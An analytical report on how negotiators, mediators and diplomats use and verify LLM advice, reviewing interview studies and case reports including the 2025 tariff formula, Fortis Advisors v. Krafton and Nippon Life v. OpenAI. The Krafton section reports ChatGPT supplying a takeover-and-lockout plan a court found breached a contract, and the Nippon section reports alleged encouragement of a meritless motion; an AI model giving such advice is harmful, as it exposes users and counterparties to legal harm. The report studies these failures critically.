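The earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024), is based on 35 survey replies and interviews with 13 negotiators. The later one, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024), is based on 30 survey replies and interviews with 14 negotiators. A further group then compared ChatGPT with a tool the researchers had built. Several remarks appear in both papers under the same participant numbers, so the two sets of interviews overlap, perhaps almost completely. When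 the papers agree, the second therefore does not independently confirm the first.

The later paper's abstract gives a total of 32 negotiators, which is the 14 interviewees plus the 18 people recruited for the comparison, according to the methods section. But the introduction says that 15 people made the comparison. Perhaps 18 signed up and 15 completed a session, though the paper doesn't say so, and it quotes a participant numbered 16. The paper also says that both groups came from the same survey, which had only 30 replies, too few for 32 different people. These discrepancies matter little because the findings are mostly themes, not percentages. The main count is of ten people who pasted whole case files into ChatGPT, which is more than half of either 15 or 18.

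Each comparison session took about an hour over Zoom. Participants spent 20 minutes using ChatGPT to plan a negotiation from a real, anonymised case file. They sorted the issues into easy ones to settle first, ones with some downside for both sides, and contentious ones to leave until later. They then spent 20 minutes on a second case with the purpose-built tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and the last 20 minutes answering questions about both.

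The tool fills in planning templates frontline negotiators already use. One of them, the "Island of Agreement", separates the facts and norms the parties agree on from those they dispute. In the paper's example, an aid organisation asks a governor for access to displaced people stranded between two countries. Both sides accept that people are stranded and that nobody should starve, but they disagree about how many there are and whether armed men are among them.

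The tool then lists possible outcomes for each issue and shows which would cross either side's bottom line (reservation value). It also marks each side's "red line", beyond which a deal would violate a core principle or carry an unacceptable risk. For any outcome the user selects, the tool can produce a table of short-term and long-term risks, including those to field staff, local communities and the organisation's reputation, with ways to reduce them. The user can correct the summaries and the risk table.

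### How participants checked what the AI told them

Participants first compared an answer with what they already knew. One said that ChatGPT answers with great certainty, so users need to know enough about the situation to sense that something "doesn't sound quite right". Another gave an example from Japan, where ChatGPT might advise a charity to seek public support for its project. That could be a valid strategy in the United States or Europe, but this participant said that people in Japan don't trust nonprofits, so everyone in the room would reject the idea. A team can tell without looking anything up that such advice isn't relevant.

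The same participant described sorting the tool's statements into three groups: those that confirm what the negotiator knows, those that are definitely wrong or incomplete, and those to verify. The last group becomes a list of questions, and the negotiator can ask the other side some of them during the talks.

Participants then asked other people. One always added "another layer of triangulation" to ChatGPT's analysis by talking it over with others before acting. Another would treat the analysis as a direction to explore and then verify it on the ground, starting with the people closest at hand. Suppose an AI system reports that the governor's main worry is armed men among the displaced. A colleague who met him last month may know that he is more worried about his superiors, and can correct the error before the team plans around it.

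Finally, a team would try to agree on what was true, which can be slow. The participant from Japan said that agreement among nine people out of ten is still not consensus there, and that colleagues may doubt an analysis that comes from only one person. Participants expected the purpose-built tool to help at this stage, because a team could put the Island of Agreement on a screen and see which facts its own members disputed. But Ma and colleagues tested the tool only with participants working alone.

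One participant would also tell ChatGPT to refer only to material approved by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and would trust the output only if it matched the organisation's official strategy. Comparing the output with the strategy can catch advice that breaks policy, but is unlikely to catch a false statement about a particular governor, whom the official material may never mention. ChatGPT may also draw on other sources despite the instruction, since the researchers found that it followed instructions inconsistently.

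### Why some invented facts did not worry them

One participant, asked whether factual errors by an AI system would harm a negotiation, answered, "No, not at all." Negotiators already work with mistaken assumptions, their own and other people's, and expect to correct them as they talk. If an AI system says that 4,000 people are stranded and the governor says 1,500, the two sides can discuss the difference. The negotiator may learn how the governor counts, or why he wants the number to be low.

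Some uses of AI also don't require it to be right. One negotiator gave it meeting transcripts and asked which questions he or she had failed to ask. This may reveal a gap, and a poor suggestion takes only a few seconds to dismiss. Others used AI to avoid becoming fixed on a single plan. A wrong answer can still help with this, provided that the negotiator recognises the mistake. One participant who valued being challenged in this way was confident of recognising mistakes, saying, "Even if AI is not right, we can tell."

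Time pressure was another reason. One participant considered an imperfect answer "better than nothing" when there was no time to get a better one. That is true only if the answer does less harm than having no answer would. A rough list of the local officials involved probably meets this standard, but a confident, false claim that a road is safe does not, because without it the negotiator would have asked someone.

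The participant who was untroubled by disputes over facts did fear that both sides would believe they agreed on a fact when they didn't. An AI summary can cause this error. If the tool wrongly lists "the governor accepts that the displaced are civilians" among the agreed facts, the organisation may build its proposal on that statement and never raise the subject. An invented fact in the disputed column would do less damage, since the parties would probably discuss it. A negotiator with little time should therefore check the agreed facts first, although they look the least controversial.

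Another participant, however, hesitated to apply AI output directly because an error could do harm in dealings with people. Some doubts about reliability came from experience. One negotiator asked ChatGPT for project milestones, got two different sets, and could not tell why they differed or how far to rely on either.

### Why they wanted options, not recommendations

Participants mostly wanted help understanding a case, which they called context analysis. This meant condensing years of meeting minutes, setting out each side's positions and interests, and finding gaps in the information. They preferred a list of possible compromises, with the risks of each, over a single recommended strategy.

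The right amount of risk depends on judgements that the negotiator or her organisation has to make. One participant explained that it might be worth taking more risk when more lives are at stake, and less when another solution may still appear. ChatGPT's advice on what to prioritise and what to avoid involves that judgement, which the participant said is "not up to the AI to decide." The negotiator's organisation or government often sets the limits, and one participant would use the tool's red lines and bottom lines to clarify those limits with the people who had set the mandate.

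Negotiators also felt that they could not share the blame with a machine. A manager or colleague who recommends a concession takes on some of the responsibility for it, but participants said that with ChatGPT, all of it stays with the negotiator. This gives negotiators a strong reason to understand the advice before acting on it, but they may still be unable to check it.

Ma and colleagues also argue that a person who starts from a recommendation tends to work backwards, looking for reasons to accept or reject it. Starting from the facts and several options instead makes her work towards a conclusion, which should keep her more engaged and less likely to rely too much on the system. One participant said that the tool had removed some first impressions that might have clouded an assessment.

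The comparison is weak evidence for this argument. Everyone used ChatGPT first, so they had already practised the task once when they tried the purpose-built tool. The researchers chose this order because the tool might have taught people a method they would then have used with ChatGPT. Participants also gave their opinions of the new tool to the people who had built it, which may have made them more polite. The researchers didn't score the plans, so we don't know whether those made with the tool were better.

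A list of options is still advice, and it can mislead by what it leaves out. If the tool offers three ways to get a convoy through a checkpoint, the negotiator may compare them carefully and never think of a fourth. A risk table can omit the most serious risk. One participant noticed that the system would not suggest anything the case file didn't mention. Bottom lines are a particular problem because the organisation knows its own, but the tool can only infer the other side's and displays the two side by side without marking the difference.

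### Why protection depended on expertise

More experienced negotiators worried less about invented facts and bias. They said they could recognise errors as they would a colleague's, and worried more about novices. One participant with a strong background in checking information said that, without that background, they might have been overconfident in an assessment. This participant thought that experienced negotiators have "enough buffers around them to avoid major mistakes", but that novices might assume ChatGPT is correct.

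There are good reasons to believe this. The first check, noticing that an answer doesn't fit the case, requires knowing the case. The second requires knowing whom to ask, and a newcomer may have no trusted contact near the governor. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people added most to an AI system's work when they were better than it at the task, and novices in the Diplomacy games were more willing to accept suggested moves.

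But experienced people may also be less worried because they overrate themselves. Self-rated expertise did not help participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments resist a persuasive adviser. A veteran's confidence can't replace a test of how many errors she catches.

Participants also disagreed about what a better tool would do for novices. One thought it would let teams work well without "huge experience in negotiation", since it produces analyses that normally take an expert to write. This could help a small organisation, but it could also give people analyses that look expert without giving them the ability to check them. A manager knows to look closely at a clumsy analysis from a new colleague, but she may look less closely at a polished one from the tool.

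The protection may also weaken over time. One participant compared AI with satellite navigation, which drivers can follow without noticing the roads. Another worried that people would stop engaging with the analysis, which is how negotiators come to know a case. If so, the next generation may be less able to catch errors than today's veterans, who learned their work without AI. However, several participants hoped that newcomers would use AI to practice in simulated negotiations, where they could learn without facing armed men. The interviews took place too early to show which effect will be stronger.

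### What the interviews cannot show

The central claim, that existing validation habits make AI errors tolerable, rests on what negotiators said they do. The researchers didn't plant errors and count how many participants caught them, or track the use of any AI advice in a real negotiation. They also could not have observed peer validation, because participants used each system alone for 20 minutes on Zoom.

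One participant's account shows how an error could get through. "Every time there's been a doubt we verified it," this person said of the team's work in general, adding that as far as they knew, no mistake had caused a diplomatic problem. Checks that begin with a doubt may miss an LLM's false statements, because these are often fluent and plausible. People also can't recall a mistake they never noticed, just as the developer in the land example never learns that she overpaid.

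ChatGPT made serious errors during the sessions. In a hostage case it gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers, and in a case about a student protest it failed to consider several points of view. Ma and colleagues report these as faults in the system but don't say how many participants noticed them, which would have been the study's most direct evidence of whether participants checked the advice.

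In the earlier study, Ma and colleagues did test the AI's work numerically. They had GPT-4 fill in templates that practitioners had already completed for the same case. They then converted the texts into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning and measured how closely these matched, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.93 for the Island of Agreement and 0.92 for a template that traces each side's position to its reasons and values. The researchers concluded that the AI's templates were comparable in accuracy to those of human negotiators. GPT-4 took seconds to complete them, while people took a week or more.

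However, similar wording does not guarantee accuracy. A summary stating that the governor will admit 40 lorries closely resembles one stating that he will admit 14, but a negotiator who relies on the wrong one may send 26 lorries to a closed border. GPT-4's answers were also consistent, with an average similarity of about 0.98 when it repeated these tasks 30 times, but a model can repeat the same error each time.

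Ma and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments have found people relying too much on AI, and call for research on whether negotiators really avoid doing so. A simple experiment could test the value of both expertise and peer validation. Researchers could insert five false statements into the AI summary of a case that a team knows well, and five into the summary of a case it has only read about. They could then count the errors people catch alone and the errors they catch after an hour with colleagues. They should also count the true statements people reject.

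### When the facts that would test the advice are secret

Confidentiality limits both the advice and the checks on it. Suppose ChatGPT recommends that an aid organisation offer to publicise a governor's cooperation, but a clerk in the governor's office has privately told the organisation's negotiator that the governor's superiors would punish him for any publicity. The negotiator has reason to reject the advice, but she cannot explain why to ChatGPT without putting the clerk at risk, so its next suggestion may repeat the mistake. She also cannot safely ask an outside specialist whether the clerk's account is credible.

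She could remove the names, as negotiators already do when they use real cases for training. But whether the advice fits often depends on the same details that could identify the clerk. A specialist learns very little from "a local official dislikes publicity," and in a small district even "someone in the governor's office" may be enough to identify the clerk.

Secrecy also weakens peer validation. Only a few colleagues may know about the clerk, and they may all have heard the story from the same person. If they agree that the governor fears publicity, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the clerk's word. The negotiator is least free to tell the people who could offer a fresh view, such as staff of another aid organisation.

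Sometimes there is no full written record to compare with the AI's answer. One participant might write down only two points after a sensitive phone call, and so had no full notes to give to ChatGPT. An AI summary of the written file would leave out the rest of the call, and a colleague who compared the summary with the file would not notice the omission.

Negotiators can get more relevant advice by disclosing more, and they seem to do so as they get used to the system. One was very worried about confidentiality at first but later felt "much more at ease" entering transcripts and documents for summary, while still withholding security protocols and confidential papers. Ma and colleagues warn that people who feel this comfortable may become careless, especially if they wrongly believe that what they type stays private. Official guidance was of limited help, and one participant described the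 employer's rules as vague and broad.

Running a model on the organisation's own computers would avoid sending secrets to an outside company, as the earlier study suggests. The later study lists practical obstacles in conflict zones, including weak power supplies and difficulty getting powerful hardware. Even with such a model, a negotiator might sensibly refuse to type the clerk's name into any machine that armed men could seize.

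### Aid workers in 2026

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports on 1,729 survey replies from more than 120 countries. By January 2026, 95% of these respondents had used AI tools for work and 75% used them every day or every week, though aid workers who don't answer surveys about AI may use it less. Most of the respondents who used AI at work relied on commercial products such as ChatGPT.

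In the survey, 54% said that AI had led to better decisions, almost 16 percentage points more than in mid-2025, but only 3% called themselves experts, slightly fewer than before. Respondents chose to take part, so some of the rise may have come from different people answering rather than people changing their minds. The results also don't show that decisions improved. A decision may seem better because it took less time or came with a well-written justification.

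Only 23% of survey respondents said that their organisation had a formal AI policy, and 45% said that it had none. The share with a policy was 39% in United Nations agencies but 13% in local organisations, whose staff were the most likely to use AI daily. Ma and colleagues' participants also described locally recruited negotiators as often having basic AI skills. A policy might require a second reader for every AI summary, or only forbid staff to upload names. The survey covers AI use, skills, training and policy, but it does not report how anyone checks an answer, and perhaps few of its respondents negotiate.

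About 30% now used AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. For a negotiator, this could remove the time between getting advice and acting on it, which is when she would check it. She can ask a colleague about a draft message to the governor before she sends it, but an agent might send the message before she has asked.

### Mediators

The closest recent counterpart to the 2024 interviews is a study of mediators, who help two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, who averaged almost 14 years' experience. The interviewees worked on workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes, so the study is more relevant to commercial bargaining than studies of humanitarian negotiators are.

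These mediators had their own checks. Some turned to other mediators when talks stalled. Thirteen met each side separately, which let them ask awkward questions about whether an offer was realistic, such as "Could you actually pay this?" A mediator could test an AI system's proposal the same way. If the system suggests that a contractor pay €40,000 in two instalments, the mediator can ask him in private whether he has the money. His bank statements would be better evidence than his word, because he may claim to be poorer than he is.

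Four of the mediators imagined an LLM drafting the agenda for them to review. Their review would be fairly strong when they had interviewed both sides themselves, but weaker on specialised matters such as soil analysis or foreign assets, which mediators sometimes know little about and have to research. The interviews record what mediators wanted from AI, not how they checked it in practice. Garcia Ayala and colleagues conclude that AI agents would also create work, since mediators would have to supervise the agents, defend their use and sometimes overrule them.

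Slides from UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on international trade law, come closer to describing a procedure. They present MAIA, an AI tool for mediation that uses only documents uploaded by the parties. Professionals check all of its output before use, and the system deletes the data after five minutes of inactivity. These rules don't specify what the professionals compare the output with or what they do if they disagree. They can use the parties' documents to check whether MAIA summarised them correctly, but not whether the documents are true. Quick deletion protects confidential information, but it also makes errors harder to trace later unless somebody keeps a copy.

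The available guidance for peace talks is more general. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds of CSIS, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, where trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation were central concerns. It recommends tests of AI designed for mediation, which IFIT's scores begin to provide, along with training, operational rules and a small pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. These steps would help a mediator judge a system's general quality, but they don't provide a way to check a particular answer on the morning of a meeting.

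The Martti Ahtisaari Peace Foundation (CMI), which mediates in conflicts, has ten *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*. Three bear directly on checking AI advice: people remain responsible for decisions, the organisation protects confidential data, and its staff treat AI output critically, as "one input among many". Treating AI output as one input among many helps only if the other inputs are independent of the AI system, and the principles don't set out steps for checking whether they are.

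### Diplomats

In *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2025) surveyed 39 people in diplomacy and related work, including ambassadors, trainees and think-tank staff. About 40% used AI tools daily, and most used them to process language. Only four used predictive analytics to assess risks. The barrier to using AI that they named most often was a lack of training or resources, which 22 people cited.

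The survey's results don't cover how respondents check AI output. The training they wanted was mainly about how AI works and how to use it. 63% chose basic concepts and 21% chose negotiation simulators, but none of the reported options was specifically about verifying an answer. With 39 respondents, these percentages are a rough guide at best.

Mamakou and colleagues also repeat accounts of AI detecting small shifts in governments' positions during trade talks in 2019 and finding hidden areas of agreement in climate negotiations. These uses would be important if the accounts are true, but the accounts are second-hand and don't explain how the diplomats confirmed that a shift in wording reflected a shift in policy.

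The US State Department has an internal chatbot called StateChat and a central collection of tools called AI.State. According to Mamakou and colleagues, the department's uses of AI include translation and summaries of diplomatic cables, which help staff who are taking over a post. They describe no checking procedure. A newcomer can verify a sentence in a summary by opening the cable it came from, if the summary identifies it. It is harder for a newcomer who has read only the summary to notice an omission, such as a missing promise to the host government, which the officer who wrote the cables would probably catch.

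The most prominent recent statement about AI and diplomatic drafting is from Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special presidential envoy for investment and economic cooperation. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* quotes him as saying on 27 November 2026 that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". He said a user can describe what a diplomatic agreement might look like, get the AI's feedback, and then ask how the agreement could "better reflect Russia's stance" and argue more strongly for Russia's concerns.

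Dmitriev described what a user can do but did not say that he had drafted a particular agreement this way. UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian report, goes beyond the words it quotes by treating them as an admission that he used AI on the terms of a peace deal with Ukraine. A Romanian report, Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with the United States about the war.

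Minval Politika's *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам* (2026) reports that he stressed the need to verify what AI systems produce, and AzerNEWS's *Dmitriev* reports that he called the human role "extremely important". Neither article describes a checking procedure, such as who reads the draft or what they compare it with.

His second question would make such a procedure more necessary. Asking for a draft that favours one's own side is proper, and lawyers do it every day. But an AI system that follows the instruction will make the text more satisfying to the person who asked, and that person's satisfaction does not show that the other side could accept it. Each revision may move the draft further outside the bargaining range while making its arguments more persuasive to its author. A drafter could ask the system to read the text as the other government's lawyer and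 list the objections. This would be a useful rehearsal, but a diplomat who has recently negotiated with that government would be a better judge of its likely objections.

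## Case reports: how wrong advice reaches an agreement

An uncaught error in an AI system's answer can reach a signed agreement in five steps. The error enters the analysis, colleagues copy it until they lose track of its source, negotiators base their opening position on it, the other side responds to that position, and the parties write the result into the agreement they sign. These steps are a model for reading case reports, not a measured process, and many errors will stop early or skip a step. Correcting an error usually gets harder at each step because more people have to agree to the correction.

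### From an answer to a signature

Suppose a city is negotiating a ten-year contract to maintain its 50 buses. An analyst asks an AI system what other cities pay, and it answers €9,000 per bus per year. The real figure is about €6,000, but the system used a price that includes fuel. The analyst could catch the error in perhaps half an hour by opening one of the contracts behind the answer, and he could correct the figure without asking anyone. An MIT-run competition between AI agents, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that text supplied by the other side can also mislead an AI adviser.

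The analyst writes "about €9,000, AI estimate, not checked". The finance department shortens this to "market rate €9,000", and the negotiator's brief repeats it. A council member who finds the same figure in two documents may think it has two sources, although both documents took it from the same AI answer. Correcting the figure at this point takes perhaps a day, since someone has to find every document that contains it and every decision that relied on it. The city can prevent this by keeping the source beside every figure and having someone trace the important ones before the brief goes out.

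The negotiator opens at €7,500, which she believes is well below the market rate. Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgements, and bargaining experiments have repeatedly found that final prices tend to follow first offers. An AI system's figures had a similar effect on the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, though they were not bargaining. A generous opening can also raise the price without any bias, because the contractor learns that the city will pay more than he thought.

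Before talks begin, the negotiator can work out a price from a source independent of the brief, such as the city's present costs or a quote from another firm. If she finds the error then, she needs a new brief and perhaps a new mandate from the council.

The contractor had planned to ask for €7,000. After hearing her offer, he asks for €8,500. She may take this as confirmation that the market rate is near €9,000, but he is only reacting to her own figure. She could still invite a competing bid or ask him for a breakdown of his costs, which would not include fuel. To correct the error now, she has to withdraw an offer, and she may lose his goodwill or the deal. He has no reason to point out a mistake that benefits him, so the errors that remain after this step, like those in the land example, will tend to favour the other side.

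The city and the contractor sign at €8,000 per bus per year. If a correct brief would have led to €6,500, the city will overpay by €1,500 for each of 50 buses in each of ten years, or €750,000 in all. Just before signing, the city could have someone who took no part in the talks trace each figure in the contract to a document from outside the city. It could also ask for a clause that reopens the price if it turns out to be far above what other cities pay. Without such a clause, the city can correct the price only if the contractor agrees or a court intervenes, and courts rarely release a party from a price it freely accepted.

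### The tariff formula of April 2025

A real case raises three questions: whether the negotiators used AI, whether the advice was wrong, and whether the error changed the outcome. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. The tariffs covered almost every country, at rates from 10% to 50%, and set starting points for trade talks.

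The official explanation, USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, comes from the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Its formula gives the tariff that would bring trade with a country into balance:

tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports fall when their price rises, and φ is the share of a tariff that reaches the import price. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. If the United States imports $100 million from a country and exports $50 million to it, the formula gives 50%. The administration halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%, so this country would face a tariff of 25%.

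The claim that a chatbot produced the tariff formula is based on the formula's similarity to chatbot answers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?*, Rohit Krishnan asked ChatGPT for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would put the United States on an even footing on trade deficits. ChatGPT suggested a version of the same formula, and he reported that several other models did too. Fortune (2025) called AI use the best guess so far about the formula's origin.

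But Krishnan's question already mentioned the deficit and asked for an easy method, and an official could have thought of dividing the deficit by imports without help. The models' agreement adds little evidence of AI use, because different models often give the same answers. In the U.S. Senate's *Questions for the Record submitted to The Honorable Jamieson Greer* (2025), a senator asked Greer, the US Trade Representative, whether his office (USTR) had helped to develop the formula. He replied that the process was "deliberative" and that USTR had published the description on behalf of the White House. The senator did not ask about AI, so the reply does not settle whether it was used.

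There is much better evidence that φ was wrong. USTR defines φ as the effect of a tariff on import prices, but justifies the value of 0.25 with a finding about retail prices. Retail prices may rise only a little even when importers pay nearly all of a tariff, because shops can absorb part of it. USTR attributes the finding to a 2021 paper by Cavallo and colleagues, which it leaves out of its list of references. Anyone could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the definition with the evidence, and confirmed it by reading the paper.

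The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research institute, did so within two days. AEI's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) puts the correct value of φ at 0.945. A 10% tariff raises import prices by 2.5% and cuts imports by about 10% if φ is 0.25, but raises prices by 9.45% and cuts imports by about 38% if φ is 0.945, so a much smaller tariff would close the gap. AEI kept ε at 4. USTR notes recent evidence that ε is closer to 2 in the long run, and the last column below repeats AEI's correction with ε at 2.

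| | Announced tariff | AEI's correction | Same correction with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 50% | 13.2% | 26% |
| Vietnam | 46% | 12.2% | 24% |
| India | 26% | 10% | 14% |
| European Union | 20% | 10% | 11% |

The formula therefore overstated most rates, by an amount that depends on the other parameter. Later data support AEI on φ. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), who also co-authored the 2021 paper, estimate in *The Incidence of Tariffs* that 94% of the 2025 tariffs passed through to import prices. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, put the figure at 90%, within a range of 80% to 100%. These are short-run estimates, but even 80% is more than three times USTR's value. The White House did not concede the point, and a spokesperson replied that the rates should have been larger, according to Confino (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations*.

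Even with a correct φ, the formula would not have measured foreign trade barriers. The White House said that "we literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers", but Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that nothing in the formula represents them. USTR argues that the deficit can stand in for the combined effect of all such barriers. AEI objects that a deficit with one country also depends on capital flows, supply chains and geography. If AEI is right, the formula was irrelevant to its stated purpose as well as inaccurate.

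It is much harder to tell whether the error changed any trade deal. Greer wrote that several countries had come forward with initial offers, but they may have been responding to the existence of the tariffs rather than their size. The United Kingdom, Argentina and Ecuador all appear in USTR's list of later agreements, even though they faced the 10% minimum, which a correct φ would have left unchanged.

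Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found a correlation of 0.49 between the tariffs importers were paying in December 2025 and the rates announced in April. Some of the pattern across countries had therefore lasted, and imports from countries with which the United States ran large deficits probably still tended to face higher tariffs. But the correlation is almost no evidence of whether the inflated level had survived. Apart from the effect of the 10% minimum, a wrong φ multiplies every rate by the same number, which leaves a correlation unchanged. No one knows what the President would have announced with the correct value, since he chose to halve the formula's results and could have chosen not to.

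Critics found the mistake quickly, but by then the rates were already a public opening position. When the senator asked Greer to commit to fixing them, Greer answered that any change would come from the President. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs imposed under emergency powers, including these. AEI's correction would have cut Indonesia's rate from 32% to 10%. Indonesia had signed its trade agreement on 19 February, one day before the President ordered an end to certain tariffs. A government that had made a concession to escape an inflated rate would now have to reopen a signed agreement to take that concession back.

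### A chatbot's plan to avoid a payment

AI was undoubtedly used in the dispute behind *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 16 March 2026. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million plus up to $250 million more, depending on later revenue (an "earnout"). The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive in control in the meantime. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that the studio's next game would trigger a payment of $191.8 million.

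Krafton's chief executive, Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal and began to consider firing the three executives. On 2 June a colleague warned him that dismissing them for cause would not remove the obligation to pay and could bring a lawsuit. He then asked ChatGPT and got the answer that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". At this point he had the same good answer from the AI system and an independent human source.

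Kim did not accept it. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger report in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that he followed ChatGPT's suggestion to set up a task force to renegotiate the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also supplied a plan in case there was no deal, which combined legal and financial pressure with control of the studio's publishing platform. The court found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT’s Recommendations Key in Defendant’s Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). The talks stalled in late June, and on 1 July Krafton fired the executives.

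The court held that the dismissals and the seizure of control both breached the contract. It reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the earnout period by the 258 days he had been out of his job, and deferred damages to a second phase.

The court judged Krafton's conduct, not the quality of ChatGPT's advice. But the advice to lock the executives out of the studio's publishing platform was poor given what could be known at the time, because the contract promised them control of the studio and a careful reader could have foreseen that a lockout would breach it. ChatGPT's first answer was sound, and Kim had a colleague's warning to compare with the rest, but overrode it.

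The advice's effect on the outcome is less clear. Kim was looking for a way out before he consulted ChatGPT, and he might have done the same with a lawyer's advice or none. The plan may have made Krafton's best alternative to a deal look better than it was. If Kim believed he could take over the studio and avoid the payment, he had less reason to offer the executives terms they would accept. This could explain why the talks failed, but so could the size of the sum in dispute. The bad advice never entered an agreement, because the parties had signed their contract before ChatGPT existed and did not agree on a new one.

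### A settlement that held

Nippon Life's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses ChatGPT's developer of causing a breach of a settlement. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a lawsuit against Nippon Life, an insurer, and the court had dismissed it "with prejudice", which normally prevents a claimant from bringing the same claim again. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged her to reopen the case and helped her file the motion. The arguments it allegedly generated included a claim that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

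On 13 February 2025, the court refused to reopen the case, according to the National Law Review. The refusal suggests the advice was poor, although people also lose motions that were worth trying. The settlement stood, so the alleged harm is the time and legal fees that Nippon Life spent defending it. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to end the insurer's suit, arguing that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

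### Why a complete case would rarely surface

None of these cases meets all three tests.

| | Did they use AI? | Was the advice wrong? | Did the error change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff formula | Alleged from similar answers | Yes, on the value of φ | Possible, but not shown |
| Krafton | Yes | Partly | It shaped Krafton's conduct; its effect on the talks is unknown |
| Nippon Life | Alleged | Alleged; the motion failed | The settlement stood; the insurer claims legal costs |

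To meet them all, an investigator would need the conversation with the AI system, evidence of the right answer, and some way of knowing what the parties would otherwise have agreed. One person seldom has all three. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant ChatGPT logs, and the surviving ones were quoted publicly only because the sellers' side sued. The right answer is often the other side's private limit, which may never become known. The party that lost may keep quiet, especially if it has clients or voters to answer to or the agreement is confidential, and the party that gained has no reason to complain. Officials can also discuss AI in general terms, as Dmitriev did, without saying which text it shaped.

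Errors in published or filed documents are easier to expose than errors in a negotiator's private brief, because outsiders can check those documents. When a court filing cites decisions that an AI system invented, the opposing lawyer can look them up. Readers can do the same with the references in a consultancy's public report, and some clients have received refunds as a result.

Suppose 1,000 agreements each contain a serious error from AI advice. If the losing parties discover one in ten of these errors, can prove that half of those came from AI, and take one in ten of the provable cases to court or the press, the public will hear of five. With only 100 such agreements, the expected number is one half, so the public will most likely hear of none. These rates are invented, but with any rates this low, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

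The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Lawsuits come from agreements that broke down between parties willing to sue, and both lawsuits here concern AI advice given after the contract or settlement. The city in the bus example would have no dispute to take to court, because it would pay €8,000 per bus for ten years and the contractor would maintain the buses.
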